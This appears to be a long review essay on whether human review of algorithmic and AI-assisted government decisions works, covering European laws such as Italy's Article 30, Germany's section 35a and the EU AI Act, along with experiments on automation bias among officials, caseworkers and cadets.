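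Some of these reasons matter little for a road contract. A construction company needs fair treatment more than empathy, although a benefit claimant may need both. The point about abduction is already out of date, because language models now routinely suggest explanations for incomplete evidence. They can also write out reasons for a decision, but it is harder to establish whether those reasons match what produced it. Ponce Solé limits his case to the technology of the time. If decisions are reserved for officials because of what machines cannot do, fewer will be reserved as machines improve. The need for an answerable person will remain, because nobody can discipline a program or vote it out of office.

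Ponce Solé also cites two Spanish scholars who disagree with him. Gamero argues that legal doctrine contains no objection to automating discretionary decisions, except where legislation forbids it. In Gamero's view, discretion exists so that an authority can adapt to circumstances, and the authority may conclude that a well-designed algorithm is the best way to do so. Huergo also considers such automation possible in principle. Ponce Solé, however, wants legislation to prohibit the full automation of discretionary decisions as a precaution, and wants lawmakers to have to justify any exception.

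The difficulty with the moderate form is deciding how much the human has to do. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Under official guidance, this right does not apply if a person has reviewed the decision in a "meaningful" way. Huq points out that the regulation does not explain how to assess the quality of the review.

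### Italy's requirement of a human contribution

Italy's 2023 Public Contracts Code writes the moderate form of this view into law. Article 19 directs buyers to use automated procedures to evaluate tenders where possible, but Article 30 requires a "human contribution capable of controlling, validating or refuting the automated decision" (translated by Galetta and D'Ancona in *Italy*). Agencies must also publish a list of the automated tools they use and take measures against errors and discrimination. Portolano Cavallo's *Digital tenders and automated procedures* (2024) adds that they must make available the source code and any documents needed to understand the system's logic.

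The requirement that an official check automated decisions came from Italian court rulings about an algorithm that assigned teachers to state schools. The regional administrative court for Lazio held that an algorithm could never provide the guarantees of due process. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, was more permissive. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, it accepted full automation of standardised procedures that use verifiable data and involve no discretion. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, it set conditions for using algorithms, including a principle of "non-exclusivity", which means that an automated process may not be the only basis for a decision and that an official must check the result and either validate or refute it.

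Italy's Council of State drew heavily on the GDPR in its 2019 rulings on automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR protects only natural persons, so a construction company that lost a tender could not invoke it, but Article 30 of Italy's 2023 public contracts code gives companies a comparable safeguard. The rulings predate the code and concern teachers' postings, so they are only a rough guide to how a court would treat an AI system's rating of a bid.

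Article 30 also leaves open how much the human must contribute. Galetta and D'Ancona suggest that an agency may need a named person in charge of the algorithm who can explain it to competing firms. They reason that an official who can explain the result can also sensibly confirm or reject it. On this reading, Article 30 comes close to requiring officials to understand what they sign. Galetta and D'Ancona also read the code as allowing AI in discretionary decisions, which the German rule on full automation does not. According to Portolano Cavallo, the code's introductory report acknowledged that most algorithms then in use for tenders merely compared known features of the bids. The firm thinks systems that learn from data will raise unresolved questions about discretion and liability.

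Italy's Law 132, adopted in September 2025, applies a similar approach to all public administration. Under Article 14, AI may only support an authority's work, and the person who decides "remains solely responsible" for the result. An official who confirms a faulty ranking therefore cannot blame the software. This is fair if the official had a real chance to check the ranking, but otherwise it makes them answer for a judgement they could not have understood. The law adopts the strong form for the courts, where Article 15 reserves to judges every decision on interpreting the law, assessing the facts and evidence, and adopting measures.

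### Discretion as the limit in Germany and Spain

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). *Ermessen* is freedom to choose what to do once a case meets the legal conditions. A *Beurteilungsspielraum* is leeway in judging whether the case meets them, for example whether a candidate is suitable for a post. German agencies generally award contracts under private law, so section 35a matters mainly for decisions such as permits and fees.

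Guckelberger (2024) writes in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that the rule in section 35a dates from a 2016 act and that most German states have copied it. A similar rule for public broadcasters, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern), lets them issue fully automated notices about the broadcasting fee if they have no discretion or margin of assessment. Guckelberger notes that tax and social law use a different test, under which authorities may automate a decision unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it. Automation under this test depends on the individual case rather than on the type of power, as it does under section 35a.

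In Spain, the reserve of humanity is stronger in Catalonia than at national level. A 2010 Catalan law allows automated action only for decisions that officials can program using objective criteria and parameters. The Spanish government's Charter of Digital Rights (2021) reserves discretionary decisions for people unless legislation provides for automation with adequate safeguards, but the charter is not binding. Ponce Solé wants parliament to add a stronger limit to the national law on public administration.

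Austria's general procedure act requires a human to approve the decisions that authorities issue in administrative proceedings, according to notes to a draft law published by the Austrian Parliament. This covers routine decisions that a German authority could automate completely, but it requires only approval.

An authority can get round a ban on automating discretionary decisions by removing the discretion. Ponce Solé describes an Estonian bill of 2022 that would have let authorities automate such decisions if an internal guideline adequately explained how to use the discretion. The legal scholar Pilving objected that authorities have discretion because many public tasks need judgement that nobody can program in advance. He argued that an algorithm's answer should be provisional, and that officials should have a duty to depart from it when fairness requires. Without that duty, whoever wrote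 the guideline would make the choices that front-line officials used to make, much as the software designers did at the Dutch grants office.

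## The view that human review is a weak safeguard

A duty to depart from an algorithm's answer helps only if officials can tell when the answer is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that they mostly cannot. He notes that many governments let agencies use algorithms in serious decisions as long as a person oversees each decision. If people cannot do that job, the requirement protects nobody. It also does harm by making flawed tools look safe and by shifting the blame for bad decisions from the managers and vendors who chose and built the tools to the employees who used them.

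Green wants agencies to show that a tool and its reviewers work well together before anyone's benefits or liberty depend on the result. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the reviewers and let the software run alone.

### Forty-one policies

Green's survey covers 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about American tools that score defendants or families for risk. He sorted them by the kind of oversight they call for.

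Twenty of the laws and bills restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. An agency can avoid such a rule by having a clerk click "approve". Twelve let people ask a human to reconsider an automated decision, but a claimant has to know about this right and use it after the payments have stopped.

Fourteen documents stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. Ten of the fourteen are about risk scores. In these, developers, agencies and courts answer worries about accuracy by pointing out that staff may override the score.

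The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but Green finds three conditions in them. Reviewers must understand how the algorithm works, weigh its advice against all other relevant information, and have the authority to disagree with it.

Green found the documents through searches, news stories and academic literature, so the totals don't show how common each kind of rule is.

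### Why Green expects reviewers to fail

In Green's view, even the strictest of these rules requires things that do not help or that people cannot do. Judges and police officers already have the authority to disagree with their tools, and he reads the research as showing that people usually make decisions worse when they override algorithms. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to check the system.

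He also gives a more general reason that goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". An agency adopts a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch the tool's mistakes. It can be harder for them to judge whether a forecast of a builder's delay is sound than to make one themselves.

This reasoning is incomplete, because a reviewer who performs worse than the software overall can still have information it lacks, such as news that the builder's best site manager has just resigned. Green replies that people struggle to combine such information with a score because they give too much weight to the factors it emphasises. This may be true of some tasks and not others, and his examples come from policing, courts and social services rather than contracting.

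*State v. Loomis* was a Wisconsin case about risk scores in sentencing. Green argues that if the court did not trust the score enough to let it change a sentence, it should have kept the score from judges altogether.

### Who takes the blame

Austria's employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive. The service has praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that staff review. Green thinks this double message lets an agency take credit when the tool works and blame its staff when it doesn't.

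In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief noted that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline, but he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Like a collusion alert, such a match might still be a useful lead if detectives checked it, but the department's leaders chose to give the tool to detectives who might not check its matches.

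*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named the pattern in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and so shields the technological system. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Madeleine Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. News reports in the following weeks blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the plant's designers had given them misleading instruments, and its managers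 had tolerated a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks.

An official who signs an AI-assisted award could end up in the same position. Suppose the software's summary of Bid B for the bypass omits a clause that lets the builder raise its price after a flood. The official signs, the price rises, and the auditors find her name on the decision. Under a rule like Italy's, which makes the person who decides solely responsible, the agency's leaders may never have to explain why she had one hour to review a 600-page bid. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in a Yale law journal, proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. It also notes that contracts often limit what the makers of AI products have to pay.

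### One reviewer with several jobs

Lawmakers rarely specify what the human reviewer should do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible roles: correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility for the result, showing that somebody has done something, slowing the process down, preserving employment, and helping users deal with the software.

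These jobs require different designs. An official who corrects errors must be able to change the result. An official who explains the result to a losing bidder must know how the software reached it, but does not need the power to change it. An official who is there only to take the blame just has to be present.

An organisation can also punish people for overruling the software it asks them to check. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids. The company behind one widely used risk score says the score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Nevada's referees would have a milder version of the same problem, because they would face an inquiry whenever they disagreed with the software.

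Crootof and her co-authors call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old method of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that software misses context, so they add a person who can supply it, but they forget that working with the software changes what that person does. Crootof and her co-authors would rather regulate the person, the software and the organisation together. American railway rules already do some of this by requiring designers of automatic train controls to account for limits on how much information an operator can process at once.

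### Making the agency prove its case

Green would make institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main check on government algorithms. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to justify it in writing. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition, because he thinks greater accuracy would not make them just. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

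| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with light supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

An accurate tool that checks whether a bid includes a safety certificate belongs in the bottom left. Choosing between the two road bids takes a good deal of discretion, so even excellent software could only assist officials, and the agency would first have to show that the software improved their decisions.

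To show this, the agency would test people and software together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use the tool. It would keep monitoring them after adopting the tool. It would also have to publish its justification and get it approved. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them.

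### The EU rule that names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a useful test of these criticisms because it names automation bias. It covers "high-risk" systems and puts its main duties on providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market. They must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop the system, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

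Crootof and colleagues objected that the 2021 draft only required users to follow the provider's instructions on oversight. Article 26 addresses that objection, but their other main one still applies. The law concentrates on the powers of the individual overseer, which may overload that person or set them up for blame. Making people aware of automation bias will also achieve little if, as Green reports, the bias persists after training.

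Too little trust in automation can also be dangerous. The captain of the USS *John McCain* distrusted the destroyer's error-prone navigation system and used it in manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards. In 2017 the ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

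The Act also requires a weaker version of the prior justification Green wants. According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, public authorities must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. Article 27 requires the assessment to describe the arrangements for human oversight, but the authority need not test those arrangements or obtain anyone's approval.

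Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Such a system may still be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile individuals. A provider might claim this exemption for software that summarises claim files, even though such summaries can sway the decision.

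The list does not mention public procurement. Software that rates construction companies' bids therefore normally falls outside Article 14, however large the contract.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment left the list in Annex III unchanged but weakened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations must now support the development of their staff's "AI literacy" rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

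Systems already on the market before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The 2024 text, in the copy published by DATUREX, already included that deadline. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a benefits tool first went on sale in 2027, an agency could therefore install it in 2028 and have until 2030 to comply.

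### What imperfect review can still do

A safeguard that often fails may still be better than none. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Of the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong, according to Crootof and colleagues. The gap is large, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, and a 44% error rate is still appalling. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors.

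Whether a reviewer reduces errors depends partly on how good the tool is. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 files wrong, and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors but also overturns 2% of its correct results. She removes 30 errors and adds 18, which leaves 88. If a better tool gets only 20 files wrong, the same reviewer removes 6 errors and adds about 20, which leaves about 34, so the agency would make fewer errors without her. This calculation counts all errors equally. If a false accusation is much worse than a missed fraud, the agency could let reviewers cancel accusations but not add new ones.

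Defenders of human review can also point out that a reviewer is there to answer for a decision as well as to catch errors. A court can ask a named official why a better flood plan was worth $4 million. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on oversight usually concentrates on the professional using the system, although the person affected also needs room to question the judgement. A named official gives a claimant or losing bidder someone to question. If her review was only nominal, though, she is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for a decision she had little control over.

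Institutional checks can become formalities too. The agency that wants the tool writes the justification, and councillors may approve a report they have not read. A test can go out of date when the vendor replaces the underlying language model. Green's proposal does not rule out human review, so he and defenders of review disagree largely about the burden of proof. He would assume that review does not work until the agency shows that it does, whereas most current rules presume that it works.

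Researchers could settle part of this dispute by planting errors in case files and comparing officials alone, the software alone, and the two together. If the combination reliably did best, Green's main premise would be wrong for that task. If the software did better alone, the agency could not defend human review as a way of reducing errors.

His claim about blame needs different evidence: records of whom agencies disciplined after a failure, whom the courts held liable, and whether anyone reconsidered the purchase. To test the claim about false assurance, researchers could check whether agencies adopt less accurate tools when the law requires only a human reviewer than when they must justify the tool itself. They could judge institutional review by how often it leads an agency to change or abandon a proposal.

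Best-value tradeoffs have no single correct answer, but researchers could still deliberately omit something from the software's summary and check whether officials notice. They could also check whether the reasons officials give match the bids.

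## Do officials accept wrong advice? The experiments

Some experiments on automation bias compare people who have an automated aid with people who have none. Others compare a computer's advice with the same advice from a human expert, or advice that suits the person receiving it with advice that doesn't. A study can find no effect on one comparison and a large effect on another, so its result is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison it made.

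### Errors that come with the aid

Much of the concern about automation bias goes back to an experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Eighty student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid and the rest relied on the flight instruments, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. It was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it performed better.

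A related study, *Automation*, compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid. It concluded that people made errors of omission because they had the aid, not because of a general tendency to become complacent. But people with the aid did modestly better on events where it worked properly.

An aid can therefore make people worse at catching its failures and still be worth having. Suppose 100 tenders are rigged and a screening tool flags 95 of them. Officials with the tool catch 98% of the tenders it flags but only 60% of those it misses, or about 96 in all. Officials without the tool read every file more carefully and catch 93.

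However, bidders can learn what the tool looks for. If they do, and it flags only 50 of the next 100 rigged tenders, officials with the tool will catch 79, while officials without it will still catch 93. Flight simulator experiments are of little use in judging this risk, because no one in them is trying to fool the instruments.

### Software against human experts

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested the idea in public administration with three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as board members of an imaginary secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score,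 and the others read that consultants had produced it. Both groups read that the score had proved 95% accurate.

The two pieces of evidence always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score had a mixed or positive written evaluation, and another teacher had the worst evaluation. The scenario resembled the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite her good record and reputation.

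Members of the public took part in the first two studies. They were plausible stand-ins for Dutch school board members, who include parents and other volunteers. Civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies took part in the third. The table shows the share of participants who followed the score by dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher.

| | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
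|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the first two studies, the source of the score made no significant difference. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the human experts. Most participants in every group dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead.

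These results count against the idea that people obey a number because it came from a computer. They don't show that the participants decided well, because the teachers were invented and nobody could say which one should have been let go. A participant who believed the claim of 95% accuracy arguably had better evidence in the score than in a few lines from a personnel officer. If so, the large majority who rejected the score were showing algorithm aversion, or a similar aversion to consultants.

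The survey also showed the score and the evaluation side by side in a small table, so the conflict between them was hard to miss. If the contradictory evidence were on page 412 of a bid, an official would have to find it before noticing any conflict.

### Why equal deference can still do harm

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by measuring whether people follow an algorithm more than an equivalent human expert. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the word "algorithm". But the test would find no automation bias in an official who accepts every adviser's conclusions unread, because they would defer equally to both. That official would still make errors of commission whenever the software was wrong.

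Suppose evaluators accept 30% of mistaken warnings about missing documents, whether the warnings come from a lawyer or from software. A lawyer who reviews 200 bids a year and wrongly flags 5% of them causes three wrongful exclusions. Software that reviews 20,000 bids with the same error rate causes 300. A hundred such lawyers would also cause 300, but they would make different mistakes from one another. If the software misreads every safety certificate in a certain format, the firms that use that format will repeatedly lose tenders.

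If officials defer to a consultant's score about as much as to an algorithm's, a rule that requires them to check only the algorithm's scores carefully will leave the consultant's mistakes uncorrected.

### Advice that fits what people already believe

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it matches what one already believes, including stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in their second study by varying only the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, while the others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background, a group that often faces negative stereotypes.

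The analysis covered the 792 participants of Dutch descent, who were more likely to act on an unfavourable prediction when the teacher was from a minority. When she had a Moroccan name, 12.3% followed the low score and dismissed her, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch name.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc predicted the direction of the effect in advance and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.042. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the name made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The more common two-sided test gives 0.083. The gap was also no longer significant when they left out participants who had not read the task properly, although that made the sample smaller.

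The algorithm did not make the problem worse either. The Moroccan name raised the dismissal rate from 6.2% to 12.9% when the score came from human experts, and from 10.6% to 11.6% when it came from the algorithm. The difference between those increases could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that algorithms reduce discrimination. The result does suggest that officials will still use advice selectively when software replaces a human adviser.

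The civil servants in the third study showed the opposite pattern. They dismissed the low-scoring teacher 5.0% of the time when she had a Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. The timing probably matters, because they answered the survey in February 2021, just after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government.

The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for closer scrutiny, partly by nationality. Employees checked the flagged claims by hand. The country's data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. The tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud, many of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up.

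A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm's score about as often as the human experts' (6.9% and 8.8%, not a significant difference). This supports the view that the scandal had made the others distrust algorithms. The survey is weaker evidence about discrimination, because it was linked to the government and civil servants answering it that month had an obvious reason to avoid looking prejudiced. It also cannot show how they would have treated a real person like Ms El Amrani, or how long any lesson from the scandal lasted.

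The scandal is a real case in which human checks failed to stop discrimination. It is consistent with selective adherence but can't prove it, because officials who shared the algorithm's bias might have targeted the same families without the software.

Beliefs that come from professional experience can have a similar effect. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 Dutch police officers a simulated AI system modelled on one the police were developing. After a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing, the system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two places to intercept them. Earlier interviews had established which place most officers would choose. Officers had said, for example, that cash machine robbers nearly always escape by motorway, so in that scenario a position near the motorway fitted their intuition.

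Across 294 completed scenarios, officers rated their trust in the advice on a scale from 1 to 7. Advice that fitted their professional judgement received an average rating of about 5.3, and advice that went against it averaged between 4.7 and 5.0. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. A short explanation of the recommendation made no significant difference to their trust.

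Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust AI when it confirms what they already thought. The averages are less stark, because even advice that contradicted their views scored above the midpoint of the scale. The study had no human adviser for comparison. It also had no correct answer, so it cannot show whether the advice officers resisted was good or bad.

It can be sensible for officials to trust advice more when it matches their own judgement. Suppose an officer and a system each pick the right one of two locations 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68). When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the officer would be wrong to trust the system equally in both situations.

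The calculation depends on the system's mistakes being unrelated to the officer's. If the system learned from records of where officers had gone in the past, it may agree with an officer only because those records reflect the same habits. Similarly, a procurement tool that learned from past awards will tend to agree with the evaluators who made them, and they may take its agreement as confirmation.

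### Right and wrong suggestions from the same chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers to measure whether advice helped. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. The caseworkers don't decide claims, but their clients rely on what they say about the rules.

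Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Experts who had audited food stamp cases verified the answers. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that each of the 94 saw suggestions that were between 53% and 100% accurate.

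On average, even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers answer more questions correctly. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right. Those with a poor chatbot (53–73% accurate) got 57%, those with a medium one (80–93%) got 73%, and those with a very good one (96–100%) got 76%.

These averages combine large gains from correct suggestions with large losses from incorrect ones. Gosciak and colleagues separated the two for 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The table shows the share of correct answers.

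| Question difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 questions | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The clearest evidence that people accept wrong advice comes from the easy questions. Caseworkers answered three-quarters of these correctly without a suggestion, but fewer than a third when the screen showed a wrong one. Many apparently gave up an answer they would have reached on their own. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy less on hard questions, because few people knew the answer anyway.

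The table also allows a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to help caseworkers. If it is right a fraction *p* of the time, they will get about 85.4*p* + 29.7(1 − *p*) per cent of the easy questions right. That is better than the 75% they get right unaided only if *p* is above about 81%. The same calculation gives thresholds of 56% for medium questions and 17% for hard ones. A chatbot that is right 75% of the time would therefore make these caseworkers less accurate on easy questions but much more accurate on hard ones. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the 81% is a loose estimate.

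This calculation assumes that caseworkers follow good and bad chatbots alike, and in the experiment they more or less did. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the rate did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. Years of experience made little difference to their results.

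The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Improving the chatbot's accuracy beyond roughly 80% brought much smaller gains, a pattern Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau".

On these questions, the caseworkers' own judgement was usually less accurate than the chatbot's suggestions. Anyone who had accepted every suggestion from a medium chatbot would have scored at least 80%, while caseworkers who had such a chatbot scored 73%. Supporters of automation can fairly cite this result for questions that have a definite answer in the rules. It doesn't cover the rest of a caseworker's job, such as noticing that a client has left out a source of income.

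Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility, and should check what they tell clients or cite a source for it. This is reasonable if caseworkers have time to look up the rule. If they don't, avoiding the chatbot on a hard question means relying on caseworkers who got 22% of such questions right.

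The experiment made it unusually difficult to check anything, because the researchers asked participants not to use Google or other outside tools. Caseworkers spent a median of under 40 seconds on each question, and more than a third failed a test of whether they were reading closely. Caseworkers also said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. A caseworker with a policy manual and a client waiting might catch more of the errors, but might also be more rushed.

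### The work of disagreeing

Checking advice and acting on the result both take effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this in an experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted. They had to judge whether the figure was right, and the table contained all the information they needed.

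Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This small extra task made them less likely to correct the AI and more likely to accept wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals would create a similar imbalance on a larger scale, because referees who disagreed with the AI tool would have to redraft the decision and face an inquiry. Referees have more at stake than online workers checking emissions figures, and a sense of duty may make up for some of the extra effort. But referees also have other cases waiting, which the online workers did not have.

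Beck and colleagues surveyed the participants' attitudes to AI a week before the task. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic factor. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions.

The caseworkers in Los Angeles showed roughly the reverse, since those who thought the chatbot more accurate scored higher. The two results are compatible because the online workers could find the right figure in the table, so suspicion led them to check it and find the answer. Caseworkers who distrusted the chatbot could rely only on their memory of the rules, which was usually less accurate than the chatbot. Scepticism helps people who can check the advice or who know more than the adviser, but it can hurt others.

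*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied officials doing something close to their normal work. Eight adjudicators of unemployment claims in Colorado handled historical cases, with an AI tool in some weeks and without it in others. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics for these questions and drafted the questions themselves. Six reviewers, mostly from the state's quality assurance team, then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

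The adjudicators liked the tool, and all eight said they would use it at least sometimes. It saved them an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which was not statistically significant, and the reviewers found no significant difference in quality. When the adjudicators had the tool, they used its draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded almost all of it only 1% of the time. The reviewers clearly preferred the edited questionnaires to the tool's unedited drafts.

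Magesh and colleagues read this as a lack of evidence for either automation bias or algorithm aversion. Their data do show that experienced officials can engage actively with a tool's draft. But the researchers planted no errors in the drafts, so the trial could not measure how often adjudicators would accept a wrong one. The adjudicators left 22% of the drafts unchanged, which might mean that they hadn't read them carefully or that the drafts were fine.

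The conditions were also favourable, because the adjudicators had no backlog and knew that colleagues would assess their work. The questionnaires they wrote without AI were much better than the ones officials had originally sent in the same kinds of cases. Reviewers preferred the trial version in 56% of comparisons and the original in 26%. Either the participants were better than average or people take more care in a trial, and in both cases adjudicators in an ordinary office would probably do worse.

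The tool may have helped some adjudicators more than others. Two of the eight said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with its help. Two people are too few to generalize from, but the pattern fits the caseworker experiment, where correct suggestions helped most on the questions people knew least about.

### Training and familiarity

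Skill and training may explain why some people resist wrong advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the public sample was limited to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong. In the easier rounds all the identifying features were visible, so participants could check the advice against a guide.

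In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets switched an estimated 8.3% of their answers to the wrong identification, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when testing was still going on. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them, much as in the first two Dutch studies.

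Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making helps to explain the gap. It may well do so, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they differed from the public in other ways. They were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is about what they would get by guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of ability. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025.

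The study also reports that cadets showed algorithm aversion in about 44% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in about 45%. These figures are hard to interpret. Only about half of those rounds contained correct advice, so a 44% rate would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many rounds in which people kept their answer because it already agreed with the advice.

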